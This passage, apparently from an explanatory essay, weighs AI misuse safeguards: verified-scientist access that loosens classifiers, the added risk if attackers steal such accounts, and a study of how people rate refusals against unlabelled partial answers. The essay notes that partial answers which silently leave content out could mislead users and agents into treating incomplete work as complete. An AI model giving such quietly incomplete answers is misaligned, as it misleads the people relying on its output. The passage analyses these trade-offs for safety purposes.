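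Checking individual scientists seems feasible. A doctoral student in the OpenAI thread suggests a yearly review of background, transcripts, grants and publications. Anthropic is offering 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, after confirming that each applicant leads research at an academic or non-profit institution. Biologists and chemists with these subscriptions are still limited to Opus models. Confirming that someone is a scientist doesn't show that they are harmless, or that nobody else will use the account.

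An attacker who steals or misuses a verified account gets the stronger model with the relevant safeguards loosened. If 1% of malicious attempts come through verified accounts and all of them get an answer, the strict classifier's overall miss rate roughly doubles, from 0.01 to 0.02. The risk reduction credited to the classifier on the developer's own model then falls from a hundredfold to about fiftyfold. Total harm rises by only about 8 units per 1,000 attempts, because some of those attackers would have found help elsewhere.

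That small increase assumes that the attackers are average. Someone inside a laboratory, or able to break into one, may have skills and equipment that most attackers lack. If each of those ten attempts did ten times the average harm, the programme would add about 81 units, more than twice the 33 that the strict threshold saved. In the Storm-2139 case, criminals stole and resold access to hosted models, though the case involved ordinary customer accounts. A developer can watch a small number of verified accounts closely and cancel them, so the 1% might be far too high.

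Outsiders have little evidence for judging this risk in biology. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post, notes that Anthropic gave outside assessors a near-final version of the model to evaluate some other risks, but has not disclosed any independent assessment of its chemical and biological risks. The reviewers want one because the company's conclusion relies largely on subjective evidence.

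### Partial answers

A model can answer the harmless part of a request instead of refusing outright. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to such partial answers. In the study, 480 Americans recruited online rated 3,840 answers to requests, such as one for classic jokes. Each request came with a motive to imagine, either harmless (collecting jokes for a book) or harmful (finding jokes to offend a particular group).

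There were five kinds of answer: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of help with a safer topic, a partial answer and a full answer. The partial answers contained only information too general to act on, with no notice that anything had been left out. Participants then rated how helpful and how frustrating each answer was, among other qualities, and how willing they would be to use the model again.

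People liked full answers best, whatever their assigned motive. Partial answers lowered positive ratings, relative to full answers, by less than half as much as flat refusals did. Refusals with reasons and offers of safer help fell in between. Zheng and colleagues also tested nine AI models, which seldom gave partial answers. One reason may be that the systems that developers use to score answers during training often ranked partial answers last among the kinds of refusal.

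In the credit calculation, a partial answer works like a fallback with a very low f. It might reduce s by keeping some attackers from looking elsewhere, while giving those who stay almost nothing useful. The ratings suggest that it would be better at keeping legitimate users than attackers. Participants with a harmful motive reacted more negatively to being refused than those with a harmless one, and the difference was especially large for partial answers. But the participants were ordinary people playing a role, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that they stayed in role.

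The study also measured opinions after a single exchange, and participants had no other model to go to. What people say about using a model again is weak evidence of whether they would cancel a subscription. Most of the questions were also about everyday matters. A vague answer may satisfy someone who is curious about old jokes, but a virologist who needs a working protocol still doesn't have one. Partial answers could keep more users without reducing L much, because the work still doesn't get done.

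Partial answers could even increase L if people don't notice that something is missing. Those in the study were designed to look cooperative, and an AI agent halfway through securing a network might accept one as complete and move on. Anthropic's fallback avoids this by telling the user that the model has switched. A developer could also label partial answers, but Zheng and colleagues tested only unlabelled ones, which may have appealed to people partly because they didn't look like refusals.
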